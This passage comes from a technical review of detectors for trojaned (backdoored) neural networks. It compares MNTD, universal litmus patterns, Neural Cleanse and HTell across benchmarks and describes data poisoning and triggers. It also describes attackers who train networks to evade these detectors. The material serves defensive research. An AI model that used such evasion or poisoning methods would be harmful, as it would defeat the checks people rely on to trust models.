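In this version a high score means that a network resembles the clean ones. The middle term penalises each clean network that scores below the cut-off, ρ. If ρ = 2 and three clean networks score 2.4, 2.1 and 1.7, only the third adds a penalty, of 0.3. The last term, −ρ, favours a high cut-off, which keeps the boundary close to the clean networks. The first term, ℓ(θ), measures the size of the meta-classifier's weights and stops training from raising the scores and the cut-off without limit by enlarging them. The constant ν is set in advance, and a smaller value makes the penalties larger.

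The one-class version doesn't require designing trojans or training trojaned networks, and in principle it isn't tied to any particular kind of attack. But its objective doesn't take trojans into account. It favours queries for which clean networks give similar outputs, and trojaned networks may give similar outputs for those queries too. Jumbo learning avoids this problem because a query for which clean and trojaned networks give the same outputs doesn't reduce its loss.

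### The main results

For each task, the simulated attacker trained 256 clean networks, 256 with an opaque local trigger and 256 with a blended trigger. Text had only the local kind. The trigger succeeded on 89.92% to 99.76% of inputs, and accuracy on clean inputs was nearly the same as without a trojan.

Xu and colleagues compared MNTD with four earlier methods. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for each label. Activation clustering looks within each class for a separate group of training examples that cause different internal activity. The spectral-signature method scores each training example by how far its internal features stand out from the rest of its class. STRIP mixes an input with clean inputs and checks whether the network stays confident, as it would if a trigger survived the mixing.

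The table gives the AUC as a percentage. "Patch" stands for a local trigger and "blend" for one that covers the whole input. A dash means the method doesn't apply.

| Test | Activation clustering | Neural Cleanse | Spectral signatures | STRIP | One-class MNTD | Jumbo MNTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch | 73.27 | 92.43 | 56.08 | 85.06 | 61.63 | 99.77 |
| Digits, blend | 78.61 | 89.94 | ≤50 | 66.11 | ≤50 | 99.99 |
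| Photographs, patch | 85.99 | 53.71 | 88.37 | 85.55 | 63.99 | 91.95 |
| Photographs, blend | 74.62 | 57.23 | 58.64 | 81.45 | 73.77 | 95.45 |
| Speech, patch | 79.69 | 91.21 | ≤50 | 89.84 | 87.45 | 99.90 |
| Speech, blend | 82.86 | 96.68 | ≤50 | 85.94 | 85.91 | 99.83 |
| Electricity, patch | 56.14 | – | 56.50 | ≤50 | 94.36 | 98.10 |
| Electricity, blend | 93.48 | – | ≤50 | ≤50 | 99.98 | 99.98 |
| Film reviews, patch | 88.26 | – | 95.70 | – | ≤50 | 89.23 |

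Jumbo MNTD averages an AUC of just over 97%. It scores highest in seven of the nine tests and ties with the one-class version in another. It falls behind only on film reviews, where it reaches 89.23% and the spectral-signature method reaches 95.70%. Xu and colleagues consider the two comparable there because the spectral-signature method needs the poisoned training data and MNTD doesn't, though MNTD does need some white-box access for text.

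The one-class version's accuracy varies widely between tasks. It is nearly perfect on blended triggers in electricity data, no better than chance on blended triggers in digits and on film reviews, and only somewhat better than chance on patch triggers in digits and photographs. Xu and colleagues leave the reason open. A defender cannot know how well it will work on a new task without making some trojaned networks to test it on, and having to make them removes much of its appeal.

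Xu and colleagues state that two of their baselines, the spectral-signature method and STRIP, were not designed to judge whole networks, and that a direct comparison would be unfair to them. To get one score per network, they averaged each method's scores over all the training examples. When only 5% of the examples are poisoned, about 95% of the averaged scores come from clean examples, so even a method that picks out every poisoned example could look poor. Activation clustering is also a dataset-level method, but it already produces a score for a whole dataset.

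Neural Cleanse is the only one of the four baselines designed for the same purpose as MNTD, and it can't handle tasks with two classes because it looks for one label that stands out from several others. It was the only one with published code at the time. Xu and colleagues wrote their own versions of the baselines and applied them to speech and electricity data, which the original researchers had never tested them on. The table is good evidence that MNTD separates these particular networks well, but weaker evidence that the other methods are bad.

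### Learning from poor networks

The accuracy gap between shadow and target models was largest on photographs, where clean shadow models were right 39.31% of the time and clean target models 61.34%. MNTD still reached an AUC of 91.95% for patches and 95.45% for blends, so the outputs that reveal a trojan can't depend much on how well the network does its ordinary task. The accuracy gap also doesn't predict where MNTD does worst. MNTD had its lowest AUC on film reviews, where the gap was smallest, at about two percentage points.

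The target models for photographs were inaccurate, though. Xu and colleagues used a small network with four convolutional layers, trained it on half the CIFAR-10 data, and got a classifier that was wrong four times out of ten. The trojaned networks that Huang and colleagues inspected used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer design, and were more than 92% accurate on the same dataset. A buyer would hardly accept a classifier as inaccurate as Xu and colleagues', so their CIFAR-10 results don't cover the networks that a defender would most need to check.

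The defender may not have even 2% of the right kind of data. Xu and colleagues tested this case by training the shadow models on substitute data. For digits, they used USPS, another set of handwritten digits with 7,291 training images, which they enlarged from 16 × 16 to 28 × 28 pixels. For photographs, they picked ten classes by hand from Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Tiny-ImageNet has no airplanes or horses, so they used rockets and camels instead.

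| Target models | AUC with 2% of the original dataset | AUC with the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch | 99.77% | 98.82% |
| Digits, blend | 99.99% | 99.57% |
| Photographs, patch | 91.95% | 83.41% |
| Photographs, blend | 95.45% | 93.78% |

Networks trained on the substitute data had an accuracy of 81.63% on the original digit task and 33.97% on the original photograph task. MNTD did only slightly worse on digits, but for patches on photographs, the share of pairs of clean and trojaned networks that it ranked wrongly rose from about one in twelve to about one in six. The substitutes were also larger than the sets they replaced. The ten Tiny-ImageNet classes contain 5,000 training images, compared with 1,000 from CIFAR-10, and USPS has about six times as many images as the defender's share of MNIST. So the test shows that a defender can use somewhat different data if there is enough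 of it, but it didn't cover data that are both different and scarce.

The difference between shadow and target models can also cause errors that AUC doesn't measure. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) reports that, with MNTD's public code and the shadow models' median score as the cut-off, test networks generally scored above the cut-off even when they were clean. The AUC can still be high in this situation. For example, if the shadow models' median is 0, clean target models score around 2 and trojaned ones score around 4, the ranking is perfect but the defender rejects every network. Such a shift is plausible when the target models have had 25 times as much training data as the shadow models, and the defender can't correct it without some networks that are known to be clean and are similar in quality to the target.

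### When the attacks come from elsewhere

The researchers who wrote the detector also wrote the attacks in the main tests, but others have since run MNTD on their own trojans. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) used it as a baseline on ResNet-18 networks for five image datasets. Each dataset had 160 clean networks and 160 trojaned ones, 20 for each of eight attacks. Some of these attacks fall outside the jumbo formula, which uses a fixed mask and pattern for each network. One bends the image slightly, and another produces a different trigger for each input.

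When all triggered images went to a single target class, MNTD classified 57.4% of the digit networks and 56.9% of the CIFAR-10 networks correctly. Calling every network clean would have given 50%. These are accuracies, not AUCs, so a badly placed cut-off could explain part of the drop from the original results. Mirzaei and colleagues conclude that meta-classifiers such as MNTD do well on known attacks but fail to generalise to new ones.

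In their tests on all-to-all attacks, MNTD's average accuracy was 23.8%, far below chance, although it had detected these attacks well in Xu and colleagues' own tests. A bad cut-off alone can't explain this, since a detector that gives every network the same verdict still gets half of them right. MNTD must have flagged clean networks more often than trojaned ones. But Neural Cleanse, which works in a completely different way, averaged 23.1% on the same networks, so the cause may lie in the benchmark rather than in MNTD.

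In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) compared detectors on networks from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition at the NeurIPS conference. Their own method, which searches for a working trigger, beat MNTD. They think MNTD fell short because it relies on its synthetic training trojans resembling the real ones, and in the challenge they did not. For example, the challenge included patches of up to 10 × 10 pixels, while the local triggers in jumbo learning are at most 5 × 5.

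The challenge also gave entrants a training set of clean and trojaned networks. The best entry was a classifier trained on the weights of 1,000 of them. Like MNTD, it learned from labelled networks, but it used white-box access, so it isn't a direct substitute for MNTD.

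## How do universal litmus patterns work, and how do they differ from MNTD?

Universal litmus patterns (ULPs) have a lot in common with MNTD, but differ most importantly in the networks they learn from. ULPs learn from full-strength networks trained in the same way as the networks they will inspect, while MNTD learns from weak networks that the defender trains on a little data. Kolouri and colleagues posted the ULP paper in June 2019, a few months before MNTD appeared, and published it at CVPR in 2020. A survey, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), classes both methods as trigger-agnostic detection, in contrast to methods that try to reconstruct the trigger.

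### The objective

A litmus pattern is a learned query in the form of an image. ULPs add a pooling function g and a penalty R to the joint objective that MNTD uses:

minimum over x₁, …, xₖ and θ of  Σᵢ L( M( g( fᵢ(x₁), …, fᵢ(xₖ) ); θ ), bᵢ ) + λ Σⱼ R(xⱼ)

As before, fᵢ is a shadow model, bᵢ its label and L the cross-entropy loss. The function g combines the shadow model's logits on all the patterns into one list. The last term penalizes rough patterns, where R measures a pattern's roughness and the constant λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the cross-entropy loss. If λ is 0 and g joins the logits end to end, this is MNTD's objective. Training starts from random images, as in MNTD.

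The meta-classifier is simpler than MNTD's two-layer network. It is a softmax classifier, which computes one weighted sum of the logits for "clean" and another for "trojaned", then turns the two sums into probabilities. Only the difference between the sums affects the result, so the classifier amounts to a single weighted sum,

a = v + w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

where y₁, …, yₙ are the logits and 1 / (1 + e^(−a)) is the probability that the network is trojaned. Ten patterns on a digit classifier give n = 100.

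A weighted sum of logits can fail to separate trojaned networks from clean ones. Suppose a clean network with three classes gives the logits 2, 2 and 2 on some pattern, while a trojaned network gives 5 for its target class and 0.5 for the other two. Averaged over the three possible target classes, the trojaned networks' logits are also 2, 2 and 2. Their weighted sums must therefore average to the clean network's sum, whatever the weights, so the three can't all score higher than the clean network. A two-layer classifier can separate them by using one neuron per class that responds only to a logit above 3, and adding up the responses.

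ULPs can avoid this problem by learning patterns that affect different trojans differently. If one pattern activates only trojans with target class 1, the classifier can put a large weight on the first logit for that pattern, and do the same for the other classes with other patterns. Because the classifier is simple, detection depends more on the patterns. The classifier could also detect trojans that raised the target's logit and left the others unchanged, since the sum of the logits would go up. Using the sum works only with logits, because probabilities always add up to 1. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) points out that MNTD's public code also uses logits.

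A patent on the method, HRL Laboratories' *System and method for detecting backdoor attacks in convolutional neural networks*, treats the resulting probability as the system's confidence that a network is trojaned. This interpretation is reliable only if about half of the inspected networks are trojaned, as in the training set. If only one in 1,000 is trojaned, an output of 97% means the network has about a 3% chance of being trojaned.

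### Why the patterns are smooth

The penalty R is the total variation of the image, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, both across and down. A row of pixels with values 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 has a total variation of 0.3, while a row with values 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5 has one of 0.9.

A row of 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 also has a total variation of 0.3, although it has a sharp edge in the middle. The penalty is therefore small for a few clean edges and large for static, where the values keep rising and falling. A 5-by-5 square that is brighter than its background by 0.5 has an outline 20 pixel edges long, so its penalty is 20 × 0.5 = 10. If the same 25 bright pixels are scattered so that each has four darker neighbours, the penalty is 25 × 4 × 0.5 = 50. The compact patch, which is the shape of the triggers in these experiments, therefore gets a fifth of the penalty that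 the same amount of brightness gets in isolated dots.

The penalty also limits overfitting, which is a risk because ten colour patterns of 64 by 64 pixels contain 122,880 adjustable values and the training set has only around a thousand networks. Kahana and colleagues limited their queries with a shared generator for a similar reason. But MNTD reaches high AUCs without such a penalty, so smoothness can't be essential to learned queries in general.

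### Pooling and dropout

Kolouri and colleagues tried three ways of pooling the logits. Suppose a network with three classes gives the logits 4, 1, 0 on one pattern and 0, 1, 6 on another:

| Pooling | Result | Length with k patterns and c classes |
|---|---|---|
| Joining end to end | 4, 1, 0, 0, 1, 6 | k × c |
| Largest logit for each class | 4, 1, 6 | c |
| Average logit for each class | 2, 1, 3 | c |

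Joining the logits worked at least as well as averaging them or taking their maximum, and the main results use it. A weighted sum of the averages is just a weighted sum of all the logits in which every pattern gets the same weights. The joined list already allows this, so averaging was unlikely to do better by detecting something new. Averaging does leave fewer weights to fit, which may be why HRL Laboratories speculates that the average or the maximum might work better when there are many patterns. With 100 patterns and 200 classes, the joined list would have 20,000 numbers, far more than there are networks to learn from.

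The method also uses data augmentation, a technique from image classification. People who train image classifiers often shift, rotate or flip the training images at random, so that the classifier learns to ignore such changes. Here the training examples are networks, so Kolouri and colleagues instead apply random dropout to the shadow models, switching off some of their neurons at random. Each shadow model then behaves like many slightly different ones with the same label, so training no longer favors patterns that work only on one exact set of neurons.

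Dropout was meant to make the patterns work across architectures, and possibly across triggers. It takes very little compute compared with training more networks, but it adds limited variety because a network with some neurons switched off still has the same layers in the same order. Dropout may also switch off the neurons that respond to the trigger, which makes the label "trojaned" misleading for that run.

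### Thousands of networks, twenty triggers

The experiments cover four image datasets: the digits of MNIST, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the 43 kinds of sign in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), and the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. Kolouri and colleagues trained sets of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 networks each, with half of each set trojaned. They trained two sets on GTSRB, one with a design like VGG, a plain stack of convolutional layers, and the other with a design like ResNet, where shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers.

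Every trojan was a small patch that made the network assign images from one source class to one target class. Of the 20 patches, ten appeared only in the networks used to train the patterns, and the other ten only in the test networks. The patches were in a corner of the image for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and at random positions for traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet. For the latter two datasets, the pairs of source and target classes also differed between training and testing.

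The table gives the results with ten patterns. The second and third columns describe the trojaned networks themselves.

| Networks | Accuracy on clean images | Success of the trigger | AUC of ULPs | AUC of trigger search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG-like | 99.4% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 79.5% | 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Traffic signs, VGG-like | 99.2% | 97.2% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
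| Traffic signs, ResNet-like | 98.1% | 97.7% | 0.96 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-like | 45.1% | 99.2% | 0.92 | – |

The two perfect scores come from the easier tests. A ten-class dataset has only 90 ordered pairs of classes. For CIFAR-10, 800 networks were used for training, so if about 400 of them were trojaned, with pairs drawn at random, about 99% of the pairs would have appeared at least once. The test networks had new patches, but used class pairs familiar from training. MNIST is easy in another way, since even random noise images reached an AUC of 0.86.

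The results for traffic signs are more convincing because both the patches and the pairs were new, but most new pairs had a target class that had appeared in training. The roughly 500 trojaned training networks had 43 possible targets, an average of about 12 networks per target. Training could therefore have tuned the patterns to how networks behave when a trojan is aimed at, say, the stop sign, which would let them detect such a trojan even with a new source class. The test patches also differed from the training patches only in design. When training and test patches differed in size, the AUC on traffic signs was 0.80 to 0.83.

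### The trigger search they beat

The last column of the table shows the score of a simplified version of Neural Cleanse that Kolouri and colleagues ran, though it is often read as the score of Neural Cleanse itself. For each pair of source and target classes, the simplified version looks for a patch that makes the network confuse the source with the target, rather than looking for one patch per label. It uses the loss of the most successful patch as the network's score.

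Some of the changes help the baseline. The trojans in this experiment work on only one source class, so a search over pairs of classes is better than a search for a patch that works on every class, which could miss them. The simplified version is also given the trigger's size, which no real defender would know. According to HRL Laboratories, this allowed it to drop the part of the objective that keeps the patch small.

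The simplified version's scoring may make it less accurate, though. Neural Cleanse compares the labels within one network, so it can allow for a network that is easy to fool in general. The simplified version compares each network's easiest pair of classes with that of other networks. A clean classifier of small photographs probably has some pair, such as cats and dogs, that a patch can always confuse, so its score would resemble a trojaned network's.

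This weakness doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. When Xu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their own networks, it also did far better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Kolouri and colleagues left out Tiny-ImageNet because the search would have taken too much computation. Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020), in *Odyssey*, later ran Neural Cleanse on their Tiny-ImageNet networks and classified 67.64% correctly, well below the accuracy of ULPs. So ULPs beat trigger search on these networks, but the exact margins in the table are weak evidence about the original Neural Cleanse.

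### The two designs side by side

| | MNTD | ULPs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-classifier | neural network with two layers | one weighted sum of the logits |
| Penalty on the queries | none | total variation |
| Source of trojaned shadow models | a small clean dataset, poisoned with a new random attack for each network | the full dataset, poisoned with one of ten patches |
| Attacks in training | patches of 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels, opaque or see-through, and whole-input blends; all classes to one target | small patches; one source class to one target |
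| Data the defender needs | 2% of the original training data, or similar data | none if somebody supplies shadow models, otherwise the full dataset |
| Inputs tested | images, speech, electricity readings, text | images |

An attacker who knows the queries and the meta-classifier can evade both designs. For ULPs, Kolouri and colleagues simulated an attacker who trains the trojaned network both to respond to the trigger and to be classified as clean, and these networks evaded the detector. Kolouri and colleagues also found that the evasive networks' logits formed a separate group from those of clean and ordinary trojaned networks. They suggest that a more complex classifier could use this difference. The logits therefore contain information that distinguishes evasive networks, but the separation appeared in a projection chosen to tell the groups apart, so a defender who has never seen an evasive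 network might not find it.

Xu and colleagues also built a defence, a robust version of MNTD in which the defender sets the meta-classifier's weights at random, keeps them fixed, and tunes only the queries to suit them. The defender can repeat this for each new batch of suspect networks with little extra computation, because the shadow models stay the same. An attacker can only train a network to evade a meta-classifier with different random weights. Under this attack, the robust version's AUC averaged about 89%, ranging from 75.60% for blended triggers on photographs to 97.27% for patches in electricity data. The defence doesn't depend on MNTD's shadow models, so it might work for ULPs too.

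### What the shadow models imply

Using finished ULPs requires no access to the training data, which Kolouri and colleagues present as an advantage. But somebody has to train the shadow models first, and in these experiments that took the complete datasets. A buyer who could train hundreds of traffic-sign classifiers with 99% accuracy would have no reason to download one from an untrusted source. The method makes more sense for an organisation that checks networks for many buyers, because it could train the shadow models once and then distribute ten images and a small table of weights. HRL Laboratories has something like this in mind when it describes finding untrustworthy suppliers on a large scale.

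In the ULP experiments, the same people trained the shadow models and the test networks, using the same data and training procedure. The only planned differences were the patches and, for two datasets, the pairs of classes. The tests therefore measure how well the patterns detect trojans with new patches when everything else stays the same. A network from a real supplier would differ in many other ways, so the published AUCs are best read as a ceiling for such cases. MNTD's main tests deliberately include a large mismatch between shadow and target models.

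ULPs have the advantage of learning from accurate networks. MNTD's shadow models for CIFAR-10 get most photographs wrong, and a trojan in such a model may look different from one in an accurate classifier. However, the shadow models for ULPs contain a narrow range of trojans, with no blended triggers, see-through patches, or attacks that work on every class.

Edraki and colleagues tested both detectors on several collections of networks. One was the public Tiny-ImageNet set from the ULP experiments. Another was their own collection, Odysseus, which has 47 trigger patterns at random positions, four architectures for CIFAR-10, and attacks with one target class, many target classes or a mixture. They also used networks from TrojAI, a detection challenge run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The figures are the share of networks classified correctly, in per cent, where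 guessing would give about 50:

| Networks | ULPs | MNTD |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet networks from the ULP experiments | 96.50 | 53.40 |
| Odysseus, CIFAR-10 | 68.63 | 92.50 |
| Odysseus, CIFAR-10, with colour filters as new triggers | 62.85 | 61.42 |
| TrojAI, round 0 | 62.51 | 65.14 |
| TrojAI, round 1 | 56.87 | 57.50 |
| TrojAI, round 2 | 54.00 | 49.00 |

Edraki and colleagues ran ULP again, and their result in the first row confirms the original one. In the same row, MNTD is close to chance on the same networks, and they don't explain why. Overfitting is one possibility, because with 200 classes, ten queries produce 2,000 numbers, and a two-layer classifier has many more weights to fit to them than a weighted sum does.

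On Odysseus the order is reversed. ULPs detected 52% of the trojaned networks on average (± 36 points), so results varied widely between runs. Edraki and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of architectures, but that can't be the full explanation, because MNTD did well on the same mixture. Attacks with many target classes may also contribute, because they spread the trojan's effect over all the logits, which makes it hardest for a single weighted sum to detect.

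Edraki and colleagues measured MNTD's 92.50% accuracy in what they call white-box mode, which they used for a fair comparison. This apparently means that MNTD learned from 80% of the Odysseus networks instead of from its own shadow models. In its original black-box mode, its accuracy was 64.16%. If that reading is right, MNTD lost 28 points when it was trained on its own networks and then tested on someone else's. The published tests of ULPs did not involve this kind of transfer.

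## What do the learned queries capture that random inputs do not?

Tuning queries takes a lot of compute because the shadow models have to run again at every training step. This is only worthwhile if tuned queries reveal something about trojaned networks that random inputs do not.

### Learned patterns against noise

Kolouri and colleagues checked this by replacing their litmus patterns with noise images, in which every colour value is a random whole number from 0 to 255. They joined the logits as before and trained the same simple classifier on them. These are the AUCs with one and with five images:

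| Networks | One noise image | One learned pattern | Five noise images | Five learned patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Traffic signs, VGG-like | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-like | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

On MNIST, one noise image detects trojans as well as one learned pattern. On the other datasets, noise never gets above 0.68, while five learned patterns reach at least 0.88.

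A single learned pattern works far better than noise on Tiny-ImageNet but no better than noise on the ResNet-like traffic-sign networks, where five learned patterns reach 0.96. Part of the advantage of learning therefore seems to come from patterns that complement one another, like the two queries in the toy example with triggers at 3 and 8.

For MNTD, Xu and colleagues compared tuned queries with the random ones from which tuning starts, training the meta-classifier in both cases. Without tuning, the AUC was up to about 30 percentage points lower, although they describe the untuned results as "not bad" overall. Their explanation is that a trojaned network behaves like a clean one on most inputs, so a random input will rarely show the difference.

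Both comparisons use a fairly weak baseline, because the random inputs are pure noise. Noise looks nothing like the networks' training images, and a network may respond to all of it in much the same way. When Oh and colleagues predicted the design of digit classifiers, they used real digits as their fixed queries, and learning the images added only 6.7 points on average. Real or realistic images might also narrow the gap in trojan detection. A defender using MNTD already has some clean examples that could serve as queries.

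### Lighter poisoning

The good result for noise on MNIST depends on heavy poisoning. By default, Kolouri and colleagues trained their trojaned networks with one poisoned image for every two clean ones. They repeated the MNIST experiment at ratios of 25%, 12%, 5% and 1%, each time with five query images. The learned patterns stayed above 95% at every ratio, while noise fell to almost 60% at 1%.

Heavy poisoning apparently changes a digit classifier so much that it responds differently even to random noise. With less poison this general change shrinks, but the learned patterns still detect some difference. It's hard to say how little poisoning they could detect. Chen and colleagues planted their sunglasses trojan with 57 poisoned images among about 600,000, or less than 0.01%. The lightest poisoning in the ULP experiment is about 100 times heavier, and the lightest in MNTD's main tests about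 500 times heavier.

### Tuning queries for a random classifier

In the robust version of MNTD, Xu and colleagues freeze a random meta-classifier and tune only the queries. The classifier therefore learns nothing about trojans, which gives another way to measure how much the queries contribute.

The toy example with a single number as the input shows how this can work. A clean network always outputs 0, a trojaned network outputs 1 at its trigger, x = 3, and the raw score is w times the output plus v. Suppose the random draw gives w = 1 and v = 0. Gradient descent still moves the query towards the trigger, because this raises the trojaned network's score. At x = 3, the trojaned network gets a 0.73 probability of being trojaned and the clean one gets 0.5. These probabilities are poor, but they rank the two networks correctly, and the AUC depends only on the ranking.

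If the randomly drawn weight w is −1, a response to the trigger lowers the score, so the query moves away from the trigger and becomes useless. With two queries whose frozen weights are 1 and −1, the first moves to the trigger and the second away from it, and the sum of their contributions still ranks the trojaned network higher. A real meta-classifier for a ten-class task receives 100 outputs, so a random draw will almost certainly include many weights that suit the task.

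Here is how the robust version compares with ordinary MNTD. The last column is for an attacker who knows the method but not the defender's random weights. All figures are AUCs in per cent:

| Test | Ordinary MNTD | Robust MNTD | Robust MNTD under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch | 99.77 | 99.37 | 88.54 |
| Digits, blend | 99.99 | 99.54 | 81.86 |
| Photographs, patch | 91.95 | 96.97 | 94.83 |
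| Photographs, blend | 95.45 | 84.39 | 75.60 |
| Speech, patch | 99.90 | 96.61 | 88.86 |
| Speech, blend | 99.83 | 91.88 | 90.45 |
| Electricity, patch | 98.10 | 99.92 | 97.27 |
| Electricity, blend | 99.98 | 99.97 | 88.79 |
| Film reviews, patch | 89.23 | 96.81 | 94.78 |
| **Average** | **97.1** | **96.2** | **89.0** |

When no attacker adapts to it, the robust version is only about one point worse on average. It does 11 points worse on blended triggers in photographs and 8 points worse on blended triggers in speech, but almost 8 points better on film reviews and 5 points better on patches in photographs. Having fewer parameters to fit may have reduced overfitting in the last two tests, though Xu and colleagues don't investigate this.

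In MNTD, tuning the queries matters more than training the classifier. A trained classifier with random queries can lose 30 points, while a random classifier with tuned queries loses at most 11. Oh et al. found the reverse when inferring a network's design, where most of the improvement over chance came from the classifier. The difference makes sense because a design choice such as max-pooling affects a network's output on every ordinary digit, and a trojan mostly doesn't.

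The defender tunes the queries for a classifier with one particular set of random weights, and the same queries might do badly with another set.

The results under attack suggest that different sets of queries respond to some of the same features of a trojaned network. The simulated attacker draws a separate random classifier, tunes queries for it, and trains a trojaned network to pass that test. Passing it would mean passing every other test if all sets of queries responded to the same features, and would not help at all if they had nothing in common. The average drop is 7 points, which falls between these extremes, although the attack might also work less well than it could.

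When an attacker tries to evade detection, the robust version of MNTD has a lower AUC in all nine tests than it does without an attack. Xu and colleagues write that in some cases the attempt makes a trojaned network easier to detect, but this is true only in comparison with ordinary MNTD, for patches in photographs and for film reviews.

### Are the queries collages of triggers?

Kolouri and colleagues offer an intuition for why their patterns work. A convolutional network recognises objects by combinations of features, almost regardless of where they appear in the image. A trojaned network has learned that the trigger is a key feature of the target class. The researchers think each litmus pattern becomes a collection of many different triggers during training, so a trojaned network is likely to detect something in it that resembles its own trigger.

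The appearance of MNTD's queries partly fits this idea. Xu and colleagues found that the queries tuned on handwritten digits concentrate on local patterns. They suggest this is because most trojans from jumbo learning use small patches. The patterns are so faint that the researchers had to increase the contrast five times to make them clearly visible in print. The one-class version trains only on clean networks, and its queries look more like whole digits.

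However, a few collages can show only a small fraction of the possible triggers. The MNIST triggers in the ULP experiments were black-and-white patches of 5 by 5 pixels, and about 34 million such patches are possible. A digit-sized image has 576 positions for a patch, counting overlapping ones, so ten queries can display at most 5,760 patches, or about one in 6,000. The test networks also had triggers that never appeared in training. If the queries are collages, they must work because a network also reacts to patterns that only resemble its trigger.

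A random black-and-white image could well contain a near-copy of a given trigger. Two random black-and-white patches agree on half their pixels on average, and a given 25-pixel trigger has about a 0.2% chance of matching a random patch in at least 20 pixels. The image has 576 patch positions, so it contains about 1.2 such near-copies on average. A learned pattern could improve on that by including features that many triggers share.

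Chance copies of the trigger can't explain why noise works on MNIST. The triggers there were always in one of the four corners, and a random image has less than a 1% chance of containing a near-copy in one of those corners. The AUC also fell from 0.94 with one noise image to 0.86 with ten. If the network were indifferent to position, so that copies elsewhere counted too, the AUC should have risen, because ten images contain about twelve near-copies and one image contains about one.

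A collage of triggers might also fail to set off the trojan, because each trojan in the ULP experiments was meant to work on only one source class. Kolouri and colleagues write that the network learns the trigger together with features of that class, and a collage of triggers contains no stop sign or handwritten 7. This may be less of a problem than it seems, because the poisoning they describe adds triggered images only from the source class, so nothing in it trains the network to ignore the trigger on other images.

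### Or do they detect side effects?

Learned queries may instead work because poisoning changes a network's outputs on many inputs that look nothing like the trigger, and the queries are inputs on which this change is easy to measure.

The best recent support for side effects comes from HTell, a detector Yu and colleagues introduced in 2026. They divide an image classifier into a backbone, which turns the image into a list of features, and a head, which turns the features into logits. HTell feeds random numbers straight into the head. In a trojaned network, the target class tends to respond unusually strongly to these random features.

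For a head with a single layer, the logit of class i is a weighted sum of the features h₁, …, h_D plus a constant:

zᵢ = wᵢ₁h₁ + … + wᵢ_D h_D + bᵢ

For the trojan to work, training has to raise the target class's logit above all the others whenever the trigger is present. It can do this by increasing the target's weights on the features the trigger activates, or by increasing the constant term in the target's logit.

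Suppose the trigger activates 20 features, which run from 0 to 1 and stay near 0 on ordinary images. Training raises the target class's weight on each of them by 0.5. A triggered image, with all 20 features at 1, then adds 20 × 0.5 = 10 to the target's logit. An ordinary image adds almost nothing, so the network's accuracy on clean data doesn't change. But random feature values average 0.5, so they add about 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5, and the trojan shows up in the network's response even though these values weren't chosen to resemble the trigger.

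Yu and colleagues tested HTell on more than 6,000 trojaned and more than 700 clean networks, covering 21 kinds of attack. It caught 99.03% of the trojaned networks and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean ones. Many different trojans must therefore change a network's last layers in similar ways. Someone with only black-box access can't use HTell, because it requires feeding numbers directly into those layers.

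HTell also suggests why static works badly as an input to the whole network. The backbone may turn every static image into nearly the same features, so a hundred of them would test the head at only one point. A learned query could be an image that makes the backbone produce unusual features, including some of those the trojan uses. Such a query would fall between a collage and a measurement of side effects. No experiment has examined the features that learned queries produce, so this remains a guess.

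### MNTD on unfamiliar trojans

A collage should work best on triggers like those used in training. Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on several kinds of trojan that jumbo learning does not produce:

| Trojan | AUC on digits (%) | AUC on photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Square patch, as in training | 99.77 | 91.95 |
| Apple shape | 96.73 | 89.38 |
| Shape in the corners | 98.74 | 93.09 |
| Diagonal | 99.80 | 97.57 |
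| Heart shape | 99.01 | 93.82 |
| Watermark | 99.93 | 97.32 |
| One pixel in each corner | 100.00 | 96.97 |
| All-to-all attack | 99.95 | 98.62 |
| Parameter attack | 99.99 | 98.87 |
| Latent attack | 99.07 | 92.78 |

On photographs, MNTD did better on eight of the nine unfamiliar trojans than on the familiar patches. On digits, it did about as well on most of the unfamiliar trojans as on the familiar patches. It also worked well on other kinds of data, reaching 93.21% on speech recordings with changes at several points, 94.32% on film reviews with "yes" added at the start and "oh" at the end, and 100% on electricity readings with one hour set to zero every weekday.

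The results for new shapes fit both explanations. The apple, heart and watermark are much larger than the training patches, but Xu and colleagues also filled them with random pixel values. A large area of random pixels contains many small random patches, so a collage of small patches could still resemble it.

The test using a trigger with one pixel in each corner doesn't settle much either. This trigger seems a harder case for a collage because it has no patch, but four pixels are easy to match by accident. A random black-and-white image has all four corners right one time in 16, so ten such images have an almost 50% chance of including at least one match.

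All-to-all attacks are more informative, because the trigger's effect depends on which digit is in the image, and a query made only of triggers contains no digit to change. The meta-classifier had also been trained only on trojans with a single target class. MNTD still reached 99.95% on digits, 98.62% on photographs and 100% on electricity data. One possible reason is that an all-to-all trojan forces the network to learn a second answer for every class, which may change the network more than a single-target trojan does. This explanation can't hold for all such trojans, because MNTD failed badly on the all-to-all networks that Mirzaei and colleagues later trained.

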